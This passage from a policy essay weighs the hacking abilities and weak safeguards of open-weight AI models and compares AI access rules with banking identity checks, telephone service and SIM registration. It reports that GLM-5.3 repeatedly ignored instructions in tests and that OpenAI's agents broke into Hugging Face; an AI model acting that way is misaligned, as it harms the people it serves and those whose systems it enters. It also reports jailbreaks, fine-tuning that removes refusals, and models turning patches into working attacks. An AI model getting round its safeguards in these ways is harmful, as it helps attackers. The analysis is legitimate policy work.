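| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

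Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, so the larger figure is probably a better estimate of the gap in general ability.

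Measuring the gap in months also makes sudden jumps hard to see. In July, British and American testers found that the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. A few weeks later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the same benchmark, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 in June. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2 when CAISI tested it.

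GLM-5.3 seems to be further behind at carrying out complete attacks. It finished 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the testing company Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Open models can also make attempts much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could afford about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

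None of these figures measures the gap in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards but not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

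### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has paid for an open model as a public good. In September 2025 three public institutions, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus. They trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer, supported by federal research money. Anyone may download the model, alter it and sell products based on it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss consortium also released its data and training code, which lets outsiders check what the model was trained on.

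Most of the safety measures for Apertus, a model developed by Swiss universities, protect people whose writing or personal details might be in the training data. The developers left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, removed some personal data and toxic text, and trained the model to make it less likely to reproduce its training text word for word. They also planned an output filter to remove the details of people who ask for deletion, and advised anyone running Apertus to download the latest version of the filter every six months. The universities can only ask people to install the filter, whereas OpenAI could add one for all its users at once.

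Apertus poses little danger mainly because it is weak. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024, which put it more than a year behind the best closed models when it came out. Attackers could already download stronger models. The smaller version has 8 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 4 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop. Swisscom, a telecoms company, and a non-profit service host Apertus for people who don't want to run it themselves. Switzerland has therefore come close to keeping the promises on price, eligibility and identity by giving up the one on strength.

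### Safeguards inside the weights

An open model's built-in safeguards are mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without giving a malicious reason. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their findings are consistent with CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the previous version.

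Fine-tuning a model to drop its refusals is also surprisingly easy, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works for longer, because a user then has to teach the model the subject instead of just persuading it to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering texts about biological threats out of the data for fairly small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. The method also suits biology better than hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

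*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, partly because most of the capable open models are now Chinese. Safer open models would help honest users. For example, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests, and a company would be better off with an agent that follows them. Safer models would do less about attackers, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

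### Are checks on closed models pointless?

Checking who uses a closed model can delay the spread of its capabilities, but at most by about as long as open models take to catch up, which may be only months. The delay is shorter if attackers steal accounts or trick the closed model into helping them. Checks might also slow open models a little, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones and cannot do this without access to them.

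But the delay applies to every new model. If it stays at six months, attackers who rely on open models are always six months behind defenders who have the newest closed one. How much the check helps depends on what defenders do with that time.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible (interview notes, *Helen Toner*, Cognitive Revolution). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly urges more work on adaptation to complement limits on what models can do.

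### What six months can buy

A six-month lag before an equally strong open model arrives can greatly reduce exposure when the defence is a software update. In the earlier example, a new model could find 10,000 serious flaws and software makers repaired 2,000 a month. Suppose that each month, half of the machines still missing a repair install it. When the open model arrives six months later, every flaw has a repair. The first 2,000 flaws remain on one machine in 32, and the last 2,000 on half of all machines. On average, 19% of the original exposure remains. The table shows the result for other lags.

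| Months until the open model arrives | Flaws without a repair | Original exposure left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 90% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 58% |
| 6 | 0 | 19% |
| 8 | 0 | 5% |

Cutting the lag from six months to four triples the exposure, so it matters which estimate of the gap is right. The figures also depend on software makers having and using the closed model from the first day.

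Project Glasswing, which Fasano and colleagues credit with giving defenders a head start, is the closest real case. GLM-5.3's weights were released on 28 August, less than five months after the project was announced on 7 April. Whether that release ended the head start depends on the measure. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is close to that of Mythos Preview, but if it trails closed models by Barry's gap of six to seven months, it would match one from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

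Z.ai added a short delay when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights because the model had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned, and it spent two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners. Staged deployment is therefore possible even for an open model. At the rate in the example, two weeks is enough time to repair about 1,000 flaws.

Published fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Mythos had earlier produced its first demonstration attack from a Windows fix in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Most attacks already use known flaws that companies have not patched, often because staff must first test the update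 or take a system offline. Software makers could use the buffer better by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them.

A six-month delay achieves much less when the defence takes years to build. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and governments would need three years to start screening all DNA orders and to stockpile protective equipment. Delaying the spread of that capability by six months would shorten the time people are unprotected from 36 months to 30. If no defence is coming, the delay only postpones the danger.

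Delay is still valuable when the potential harm is very large. If the chance of such an attack were 2% a year, a six-month delay would avoid a risk of about 1%, which could justify a lot of tedious identity checks. But the danger would still begin once a capable open model was released, so a government would achieve more by getting developers to test for such abilities and filter their data before publishing weights. The White House's voluntary reviews do not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A US rule would also not bind developers in China.

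### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the case for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to deny people direct access to it. He predicted that this would give the few companies with full access an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them, and that rivals would steal the weights or spend about $100 million to train their own. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and he expected broad access to help many more people find and counter threats.

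Howard was right that dangerous abilities would be hard to contain, although they have spread largely because companies chose to publish their models' weights. His remedy works best where the authorities can find the user or guard the laboratory, and much less well against an anonymous hacker abroad. He also thought that AI could identify what needed protection, but admitted that securing it all, including every benchtop DNA printer, would be a big job. The adaptation buffer matters because a model can find a weakness in minutes, while people take months or years to fix it everywhere.

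There is some evidence that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals don't.

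By 2025, some leading American companies were moving towards a compromise in which open models could be released as long as they stayed behind the frontier, on the reasoning that developers better understand the risks of older abilities. OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the closed GPT-5, which came out two days later. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, criticises this compromise and warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a handful of firms. It argues for restricting open models only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce, though it accepts compulsory outside testing before release if necessary.

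The commentary's claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages now looks weak. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign within weeks of the commentary's publication, and the British tests have since shown that models have far stronger hacking skills. The commentary's warning about dependence looks more convincing after the June order.

The compromise rests on a doubtful comparison. An open model six months behind GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than Astra, but the public can use Astra only with its safeguards on. The risk of misuse depends more on whether a new open model is stronger than the best one attackers can already run without safeguards. By that standard, Apertus added almost no risk, whereas GLM-5.3 added a good deal. A government that wants to guarantee private and anonymous access could publish the weights of any model no stronger than existing open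 ones and lose very little safety. It could offer its stronger models as a hosted service, with filters and monitoring, and publish their weights once other developers' open models have caught up.

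## Guaranteed bank accounts and identity checks

A government that hosts its stronger models has to decide how much to find out about each user. Banking is the closest precedent, because European law guarantees almost every resident a basic account while requiring banks to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who opens one.

### The European right to an account

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/92/EU* (2014) gives consumers who live legally in the EU the right to a "payment account with basic features". The right extends to homeless people, asylum seekers, and people without a residence permit whom the authorities cannot expel. Consumers can apply in any member state, though a state may ask them to show a genuine interest in having an account there. These accounts must also be available from banks that aren't online-only.

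Holders can deposit money, withdraw cash, pay by card (including online), set up direct debits and make transfers. The account is free or carries a reasonable fee, which must take into account national incomes and what banks usually charge. Holders have no right to an overdraft. The guarantee covers price, eligibility and mostly amount of use, but not anonymity.

A bank has ten business days to open the account or refuse. It must refuse if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Member states may also let banks turn away people who already have an equivalent account in the country, and may add a few narrow grounds for refusal to prevent abuse.

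A bank that refuses to open an account must immediately give the applicant the specific reason, in writing and free of charge, and explain how to complain and which authority and dispute body to contact. It can withhold the reason if disclosure would undermine national security, public policy or the anti-money-laundering rules. This exception keeps detection methods secret, but an innocent person who resembles a launderer may have nothing specific to contest. Even so, most refused applicants get more explanation than people who fail the identity check for OpenAI's cyber models, because support staff cannot tell those people which check they failed.

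Banks can close a basic account immediately if the holder deliberately used it for illegal purposes, or lied to get an account they had no right to. If the holder has moved out of the EU, opened a second account or made no transaction for more than two years, the bank normally has to give two months' notice.

A guaranteed AI service could copy these rules almost unchanged. The word "deliberately" would protect the nurses and crime novelists whom monitoring software repeatedly flags, because an odd question would not be enough to end their access.

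### How many people the right reaches

The European Commission's *Rapport från kommissionen om sammanställning av specifika betalkontorelaterade uppgifter från medlemsstater* (2025) counted 1,955,125 basic accounts opened in 2023 and 24,545 refused applications, a refusal rate of 1.2%. But the Romanian figure includes every kind of account, and Greek customers use standard accounts as basic ones. Without those two countries, banks opened about 876,000 accounts and refused 2.5% of applications. The rate varies widely between countries:

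| Country | Basic accounts opened in 2023 | Applications refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 228,135 | 941 | 0.4% |
| Germany | 175,367 | 2,968 | 1.7% |
| Ireland | 136,992 | 4,642 | 3.3% |
| Portugal | 41,265 | 2,379 | 5.5% |
| France | 26,052 | 4,636 | 15.1% |
| Spain | 17,143 | 3,426 | 16.7% |

Spain's rate doubled in a year, from 8.3% in 2022. The main reasons member states gave for refusals were money-laundering and KYC rules, an existing account, bad past experience with the customer, problems with documents, and residence outside the EU. The Commission did not count how often each reason applied, so nobody can tell from its figures how many of the 3,426 Spanish applicants were suspected criminals and how many lacked the right papers.

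Refusal rates also leave out people who never apply. In 2021, five years after the right took effect, about three in ten Romanians over 15 had no bank account, and the share in Bulgaria and Hungary was 12% to 16%, according to Euronews (2024). At 12%, about a million Hungarians had no account, yet Hungarian banks reported opening only 761 basic accounts in 2023. Some of the million may have opened ordinary accounts since, and others may not want one. Still, Finance Watch (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on financial regulation, concluded that the directive may be falling short of its aim. A legal right to AI could also fail to reach people, especially those who have never heard of the right.

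### India's small accounts

India lets people without identity documents open an account, but limits what they can do with it. To open a "small account", the applicant provides a photograph and signs or leaves a thumbprint in front of a bank officer. Prisoners do this in front of the officer in charge of the jail. People with an Aadhaar number, India's biometric identity number, can instead open an account remotely with a one-time code sent to their registered phone, and this account has higher caps. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) sets the following limits:

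| | Small account | Remote account with Aadhaar code | Fully verified account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | ₹50,000 | ₹100,000 | No cap |
| Deposits per year | ₹100,000 | ₹200,000 | No cap |
| Withdrawals and transfers per month | ₹10,000 | No separate cap | No cap |
| Duration without a full check | 12 months, or 24 if the holder has applied for an identity document | 12 months | Not applicable |

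At ₹90 to the dollar, a small account can hold about $560, receive $1,100 a year and pay out $110 a month. Welfare payments do not count towards the cap on the balance. The bank must fully identify the holder before the account can receive money from abroad, or if it suspects money laundering.

These caps make small accounts nearly useless for large-scale laundering. A criminal would need 100 small accounts to move ₹10 million (about $111,000) through in a year. Withdrawing it all in one month would take 1,000 accounts, because each allows withdrawals of only ₹10,000 a month. The bank must check the caps before each transaction, so it can limit the damage without first working out whether a customer is honest.

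The caps only work if one person can't open hundreds of accounts. For accounts opened remotely, the caps apply to all of a customer's deposit accounts combined, and customers must declare that they have not opened another such account at any other institution. The bank also marks these accounts in a central register so that other institutions don't treat the weak identity check as a full one.

A time limit like India's would be hard to justify for AI. It encourages people to get proper documents, but those who cannot get any may eventually lose their accounts, which would defeat the purpose of a guarantee.

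Jan Dhan, an Indian government programme launched in 2014, led to 450 million new accounts by April 2022, according to a summary of World Bank findings by the exam-preparation site C4S Courses. Not all of these were small accounts, and in 2021, 35% of Indian account holders had made no transaction for at least a year. By the World Bank's 2025 report, the share without an active account had fallen to about 16%, compared with an average of 4% in other low- and middle-income economies, according to Outlook Money's *Indian women still struggle to use financial services says World Bank report*.

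Identity records also go out of date. By 2025 Indian banks had a large backlog of customers whose details needed updating, including people who received government benefits through their accounts. Rediff's *RBI Eases KYC Deadline For Low-Risk Customers* (2025) reports that the Reserve Bank told banks to let low-risk customers keep making transactions and gave those customers until at least June 2026 to update their details. Without this extension, checks meant to stop criminals could have cut people off from their benefits because of an old address. A universal AI service that required periodic checks would need similar leniency.

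### The international rule on risk

India's tiers fit the approach recommended by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF expects governments and banks to use simpler checks for customers who pose little risk and stricter ones for those who pose more. FATF (2025) clarified in February that remote customers count as potentially higher-risk only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions. Later that year, it published new guidance on bringing more people into the banking system.

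FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, argued that this also helps the police, because it shrinks the informal markets where criminals hide. She said most people without access to financial services face high costs or lack documents, and do not pose a higher risk. The World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) reports that 1.3 billion adults still have no financial account, although nearly 80% of the world's adults now have one, up from 50% in 2011.

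One of FATF's examples suggests a design for AI access. In Sweden, the bankers' association and the Migration Agency set up an online process in which the agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to the bank. The state thus supplies the proof that its own rules require, so asylum seekers don't have to find it themselves. A government that guaranteed AI access subject to an identity check could take on the same duty.

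In Singapore, banks offer limited accounts to people who pose a higher risk, such as those who have committed serious financial crimes. The accounts meet basic needs, and the banks monitor them more closely. An AI company could treat banned users similarly by giving them an older model without agent features and reviewing more of their requests. Someone who had used a chatbot for fraud could then still ask about a medical appointment, and the company would not have to choose between breaking its guarantee and restoring full access. This would not suit someone who had tried to make a weapon, unless the older model was too weak to help with that.

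### De-risking

Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers because they consider it too expensive or risky to check each one, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families, won a court injunction to delay the closure. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. About 6% had lost an account.

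An example with invented figures shows the incentive. Suppose a bank earns €20 a year from a basic account and spends €100 on an investigation each time its software flags one. If the software flags 30% of customers from a certain country every year, the bank loses an average of €10 a year on each customer from that country, even if they are all honest. Regulators can also fine the bank heavily for missing a launderer, while wrongly closing an account usually costs it little.

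A free AI service would face a stronger version of the same incentive, since its users bring in no subscription revenue. If a company were liable for attacks that its users carried out but not for wrongful bans, it might block an entire nationality or stop answering chemistry students. The EU's list of permitted reasons for closing an account counters this incentive well because it requires a bank to find fault with the individual. However, the directive protects only consumers, so it would not have helped Dahabshiil. Similarly, an AI guarantee for residents would not help a small charity unless the government included organisations.

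### Hired accounts

Money mules are people who lend or rent their verified bank accounts to criminals, sometimes without realising that the money is stolen. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, investigators identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters. In June 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation alleged that criminals had opened about 850,000 mule accounts at more than 700 bank branches.

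Caps on small accounts make it less profitable for launderers to hire mules to open them. If a mule charges ₹2,000 for a small account that can take in ₹100,000 a year, the fee is 2% of the money moved. If the same fee buys a fully verified account that moves ₹5 million before the bank closes it, the fee is 0.04%. Launderers will therefore prefer verified accounts. The caps keep weak identity checks from becoming the easiest route for laundering, but they don't stop launderers from hiring mules who have verified accounts. Residents who resell their shares of compute would be the AI equivalent of mules.

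### What the checks achieve for their cost

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. It estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of that money, probably around 0.2%. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

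These estimates are rough, because nobody can observe most laundering directly. They also measure success mainly by the money recovered. Identity checks may deter some people from fraud by leaving them no safe way to collect the proceeds, and bank records help the police solve crimes even when the money has gone, but researchers have no good estimate of either benefit. Even so, the figures show that organised criminals still keep nearly all of their money after more than thirty years of identity checks, so a government should not expect KYC on a chatbot to stop organised hackers.

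The cost of verification depends heavily on how many people the operator checks. In the earlier example, a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are serious misusers. At $2 a person, checking everyone costs $20 million, which is $200,000 per misuser if the check stops all of them and $2 million if it stops a tenth. If the operator checks only the 100,000 people who want to run agents for hours, and half of the misusers are among them, the cost falls to $200,000, or $4,000 per misuser if the check stops all 50. The other 50 would remain on the ordinary service, where the operator would have to rely on refusals and monitoring.

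### Limits on volume and on capability

Caps suit banking because the harm from laundering is roughly proportional to the amount moved. The harm from some AI misuse also grows with use, but other misuse requires only a few answers. The table compares a cap of thirty short answers a day with a cap on capability, meaning a weaker model or one that lacks certain functions.

| Misuse | What the user needs | Effect of a volume cap | Effect of a capability cap |
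|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam and scam messages | Thousands of answers | Large | Small, because older models write well enough |
| Instructions for a weapon | Perhaps a few dozen answers | Very small | Large, if the weaker model cannot supply them |
| An automated attack on a network | An agent working for hours | Large, if accounts are hard to get | Large |

A cap low enough to stop someone from getting a few dozen answers would also stop a pupil from finishing a week's homework. Even the would-be weapon maker in the earlier example, who needed 150 answers, would get them in five days at thirty a day.

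Banks also have more chances to intervene than AI companies do. They can freeze stolen money and sometimes return it, whereas an AI company can't take back an answer. Criminals can avoid banks by using cash, much as attackers can avoid AI companies by using open-weight models. But a criminal who wants to buy a house with physical cash will usually have to explain where the money came from to a bank or a lawyer eventually, while an attacker with a good enough open-weight model never has to return to a service that makes checks.

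Capping a model's capability makes its answers worse on every subject, whereas India's caps on small accounts don't reduce what each rupee can buy. If people without identity papers could only use an old model, an asylum seeker might get poor advice on an appeal because the government was worried about hacking. It would be fairer to give everyone the same general model and withhold only the functions that create the risk. India's ban on foreign transfers into small accounts does this for banking by blocking one risky use without affecting the rest of the account. AI companies already take a similar approach with verified tiers, which relax refusals on hacking only for approved users.

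Long-running agents are the closest match to banking because their users need a lot of computing time, which an operator can measure and limit. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over the British test network with its safeguards off. If unverified users could run an agent for one hour a day, the same attack would take one account 16 days, assuming the agent could save its progress. An operator with a 10% chance of noticing the attack on any given day would have an 81% chance of noticing it within that time. An attacker with 16 accounts could still finish in a day, so the limit would need the same protection against multiple accounts as India's caps.

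The operator would also have to keep lowering the limit, because a cap on computing time gets looser as models improve, whereas inflation makes a cap of ₹10,000 stricter each year. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, needed 42.6 hours for the same network, so at one hour a day it would have taken 43 days. A regulator could handle this by defining the cap by its result, such as "no unverified account can complete the test attack in less than a month", and having the operator test each new model against it before release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would mean about half an hour a day.

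## Telephone service and public libraries

American telephone companies developed under rules almost opposite to those for banks. They had to serve anyone who asked, and the law mostly forbade them to listen to calls. Public libraries also serve nearly everyone, and many delete the record of a loan once the book comes back. Both have had to deal with fraud or crime, and with governments that wanted to know who was using the service.

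### Universal service and the duty to serve

Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, popularised the phrase "universal service" after 1907. He mainly wanted a single connected network, because customers of rival phone companies could not call each other. The Communications Act of 1934 set the broader aim of making service available, as far as possible, to all Americans at reasonable charges. Phone companies now pay into a federal fund that subsidises service for poor households, remote areas, schools and libraries.

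The duty to serve is separate from universal service and older than the telephone. Courts had long required ferries and inns to accept any customer who could pay, and the 1934 act put phone companies under a similar duty. The duty concerns who is eligible for service, so a company could meet it while charging more than a poor family could afford. Universal service is mainly a promise to keep the price affordable.

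Phone companies can still cut off people who don't pay. A 1961 federal law also requires them to cut off a line if the police notify them in writing that someone is using it for illegal betting. The customer gets reasonable notice and can ask a court to keep the line open. An AI guarantee could use a similar procedure for suspected small-scale fraud, so that the company would not be both accuser and judge, but the procedure would be too slow for an attack in progress.

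Federal wiretap law lets a phone company listen to calls only for narrow reasons, such as checking the quality of a line or protecting its own property. Phone companies can still limit bulk abuse without listening. Since 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, has let them block suspected robocalls by default, based on patterns such as a sudden burst of very short calls. An AI operator could similarly detect automated use from the timing and number of requests, without reading them. Like a cap on volume, this would miss someone who wants only a few dangerous answers.

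### Lifeline and its ineligible claims

The FCC created Lifeline in 1985, when it feared that the break-up of AT&T would raise local phone charges. The programme takes up to $9.25 a month off a household's phone or internet bill, and more on tribal land. The FCC says people qualify if their household income is at most 135% of the federal poverty guidelines, or if they are in certain other programmes, such as food benefits or Medicaid. According to GAO's *FCC Has Implemented the Lifeline National Verifier* (2021), Lifeline cost $982 million and supported 6.9 million people in 2019, which works out to about $142 per person.

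False claims became a serious problem after the FCC admitted prepaid mobile companies to the subsidy program in the 2000s. Many of these companies offered free plans and relied on the subsidy for revenue. Each company checked its own customers' eligibility, even though it lost revenue whenever it turned someone away, and it could not see whether a competitor had already signed up the same person. Reviews in the early 2010s found more than a million duplicate subscriptions.

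In 2014 the FCC opened a national database to prevent duplicate discounts. A phone company submits an applicant's name, address, date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number, and learns whether the applicant already has the discount. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found significant progress on duplicates and ineligible subscribers in 2015.

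Another GAO audit, in 2017, suggested that the database had worked better against duplicates than against false claims of eligibility. The auditors found only about 5,500 possible duplicates. But when they checked 3.5 million subscribers against records of the benefits they claimed to receive, they could not confirm that about 1.2 million were eligible. They also found about 6,400 subscribers the government had listed as dead, and 12 of 19 phone companies approved applicants the auditors had invented. At $9.25 a month, 5,500 duplicates would cost about $610,000 a year. If all 1.2 million unconfirmed subscribers were ineligible, they would cost $133 million a year.

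The larger figure is an upper limit. Free Press' *GAO's Lifeline Report Highlights Importance of Ongoing Program Reforms* points out that failing to confirm someone's eligibility does not prove that they are ineligible. For example, a benefits record may be out of date or spell a name differently.

### The National Verifier

The FCC then took the decision about who was eligible away from the phone companies. According to an FCC filing, the agency introduced its National Verifier in stages between late 2017 and December 2020. The system searches state and federal benefits databases for the applicant. If it finds no match, the applicant can send in documents for a person to review.

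This removed the companies' incentive to approve everyone but made applying harder for some eligible people. GAO found that the FCC had not made the public aware of the Verifier, given tribal governments the information they needed to help applicants, or made it easy to submit documents. Lifeline enrolment fell by more than 40% between the end of 2016, when the programme supported 12.3 million households, and 2019. Some who left were surely ineligible, but companies and programme rules also changed in those years, and nobody has established how many eligible people lost the discount because of the new checks.

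At this scale, even a low error rate affects many people. The Verifier decided 15 million Lifeline applications in 2025, according to USAC's *2026 National Verifier Annual Report and Data* (2026). If it wrongly rejected 2% of them, that would be 300,000 mistakes a year, though the number of people affected could be lower because some apply more than once. A government AI programme with a similar check would need money to publicise itself and to help people whose records don't match.

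Neither the Verifier nor the duplicates database needs records of whom a subscriber calls. The phone company has those records, but the office that decides eligibility does not. An AI programme could similarly have one body confirm who is eligible and another run the chatbot, as Malta's appears to do.

If Lifeline subscribers pay nothing for their service and don't use it for 30 days, the company must warn them, and it ends the subsidy if they still haven't used it 15 days later. A universal AI service could suspend unused accounts under a similar rule, leaving fewer unwatched accounts for thieves to take over. The operator would need to know only the date of each account's last login, and it should let people reopen a suspended account the same day they ask.

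### Compulsory SIM registration

Lifeline checks only people who want a discount, but many governments require a name for every mobile phone line. *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020*, by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, counted 155 countries that required buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* gives a count of 157 for the following year. The United States has no such national rule, so someone who fails the Lifeline check can still buy a prepaid phone without giving a name.

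Governments usually justify SIM registration as a way to fight crime, but evidence that it works is scarce. In 2012 the European Commission asked EU states for proof of the benefits and concluded that registration did not help criminal investigations. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* finds no empirical evidence that it directly reduces crime, and the law journal article *Missed Connections* reaches a similar conclusion. GSMA's members have an interest in that finding because they pay for much of the registration work. The effect is also hard to measure because governments tend to introduce registration during a crime wave and alongside other measures. More than 150 governments have had the opportunity to produce a convincing study, but none of these sources found one.

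Registration may work better against people who need many numbers than against those who need one. In the Cambridge data on fake accounts, passing a phone check cost $4.67 more in Japan than in the United States, partly because of Japan's photo-ID rules. That difference adds $46,700 for a spammer who needs 10,000 numbers but hardly matters to a kidnapper who needs one.

People without identity documents bear much of the burden of mandatory SIM registration. Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration* lists undocumented migrants among those who may be unable to get a SIM card. GSMA notes that existing users who miss a government's registration deadline normally lose their connection, which can also cut them off from their bank, their employer and any AI service that sends login codes by text message.

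### Mexico's three registers

Mexico has tried registration three times. Its first register, RENAUT, began in 2009 as a response to kidnapping and telephone extortion, and the government abandoned it about three years later. Access Now's *Mexico’s president can prevent a privacy disaster* (2021) calls it "failed and defunct" and finds no proof that it reduced extortion.

In April 2021 Congress approved a second register, PANAUT, which would have added fingerprints or eye scans. Phone companies were to collect these from the users of more than 120 million lines and send them to a database run by the telecoms regulator. The police could have requested the data. Courts suspended the plan, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court struck it down. Garrison and Hilaire (2022) report in *Mexico's top court strikes down controversial cellphone registry with biometric data* that nine of the eleven justices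 voted to invalidate the whole register and the other two voted to invalidate part of it. R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, says the Court took into account that the authorities could have got the data without a judge's permission.

The Court also thought there were less invasive ways to reduce phone crime. AP's *Mexican court strikes down cellphone personal date registry* (2022) explains that extortionists, some calling from prison, usually used stolen or prepaid phones that the law would hardly have affected. South Korea's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it ended the real-name rule for websites.

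The third register began on 9 January 2026. Every mobile line must now belong to a named person or company, but phone companies, not the government, keep the data, according to El Cronista's *Evita que el gobierno bloquee tu línea telefónica*. This avoids a central database that thieves could steal all at once. Keeping the data with companies does not by itself answer the objection about judges, because a company may have to hand over its records as a government agency would.

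The rollout has been difficult. Gutiérrez's *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (2026) describes customers who discovered in June that their phone company had registered them without asking. The regulator had allowed companies to do this for customers on monthly contracts. Deadlines depend on the last digit of the phone number, and when the first one passed in August, about 2.5 million users had not registered. El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) adds that customers reported faults in the companies' registration systems, and that the regulator expected to reactivate about 2.6 million lines within days.

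By November the register had led to the disconnection of 7.6 million lines, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Registro obligatorio provoca pérdida de millones de usuarios* (2026). Some were probably spare SIM cards that nobody missed. If, for example, one in a thousand lines belonged to an extortionist, the register would have cut off 7,600 extortionists' lines and almost 7.6 million others, and the extortionists could replace theirs with a stolen phone.

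Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026) reports that 107.8 million mobile lines were registered by 5 December. The regulator expects about 119 million in total, which would make the register 91% complete. However, Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026) cites a market research firm that counted 157.1 million active lines at mid-year. By that count, only 69% of lines have a registered owner. It is too early to know whether extortion will fall.

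Suspended lines can still reach emergency services and receive earthquake alerts. Like Singapore's limited bank accounts, this preserves the most basic use of the service. For an AI service, that might be asking urgent questions about health or safety.

### South Korea's face checks

South Korea has long required identification for phone contracts, but criminals use forged or stolen ID cards to register phones in other people's names, then use those phones for telephone fraud. Since 6 July 2026, people who take out a new contract or move their number to another company have therefore had to provide a face scan, a mobile ID, or an official residence record issued the same day, in addition to an ID card (Park Hyung-bin, 2026, *휴대폰 개통 오늘부터 까다로워진다…신분증만으론 안 된다*).

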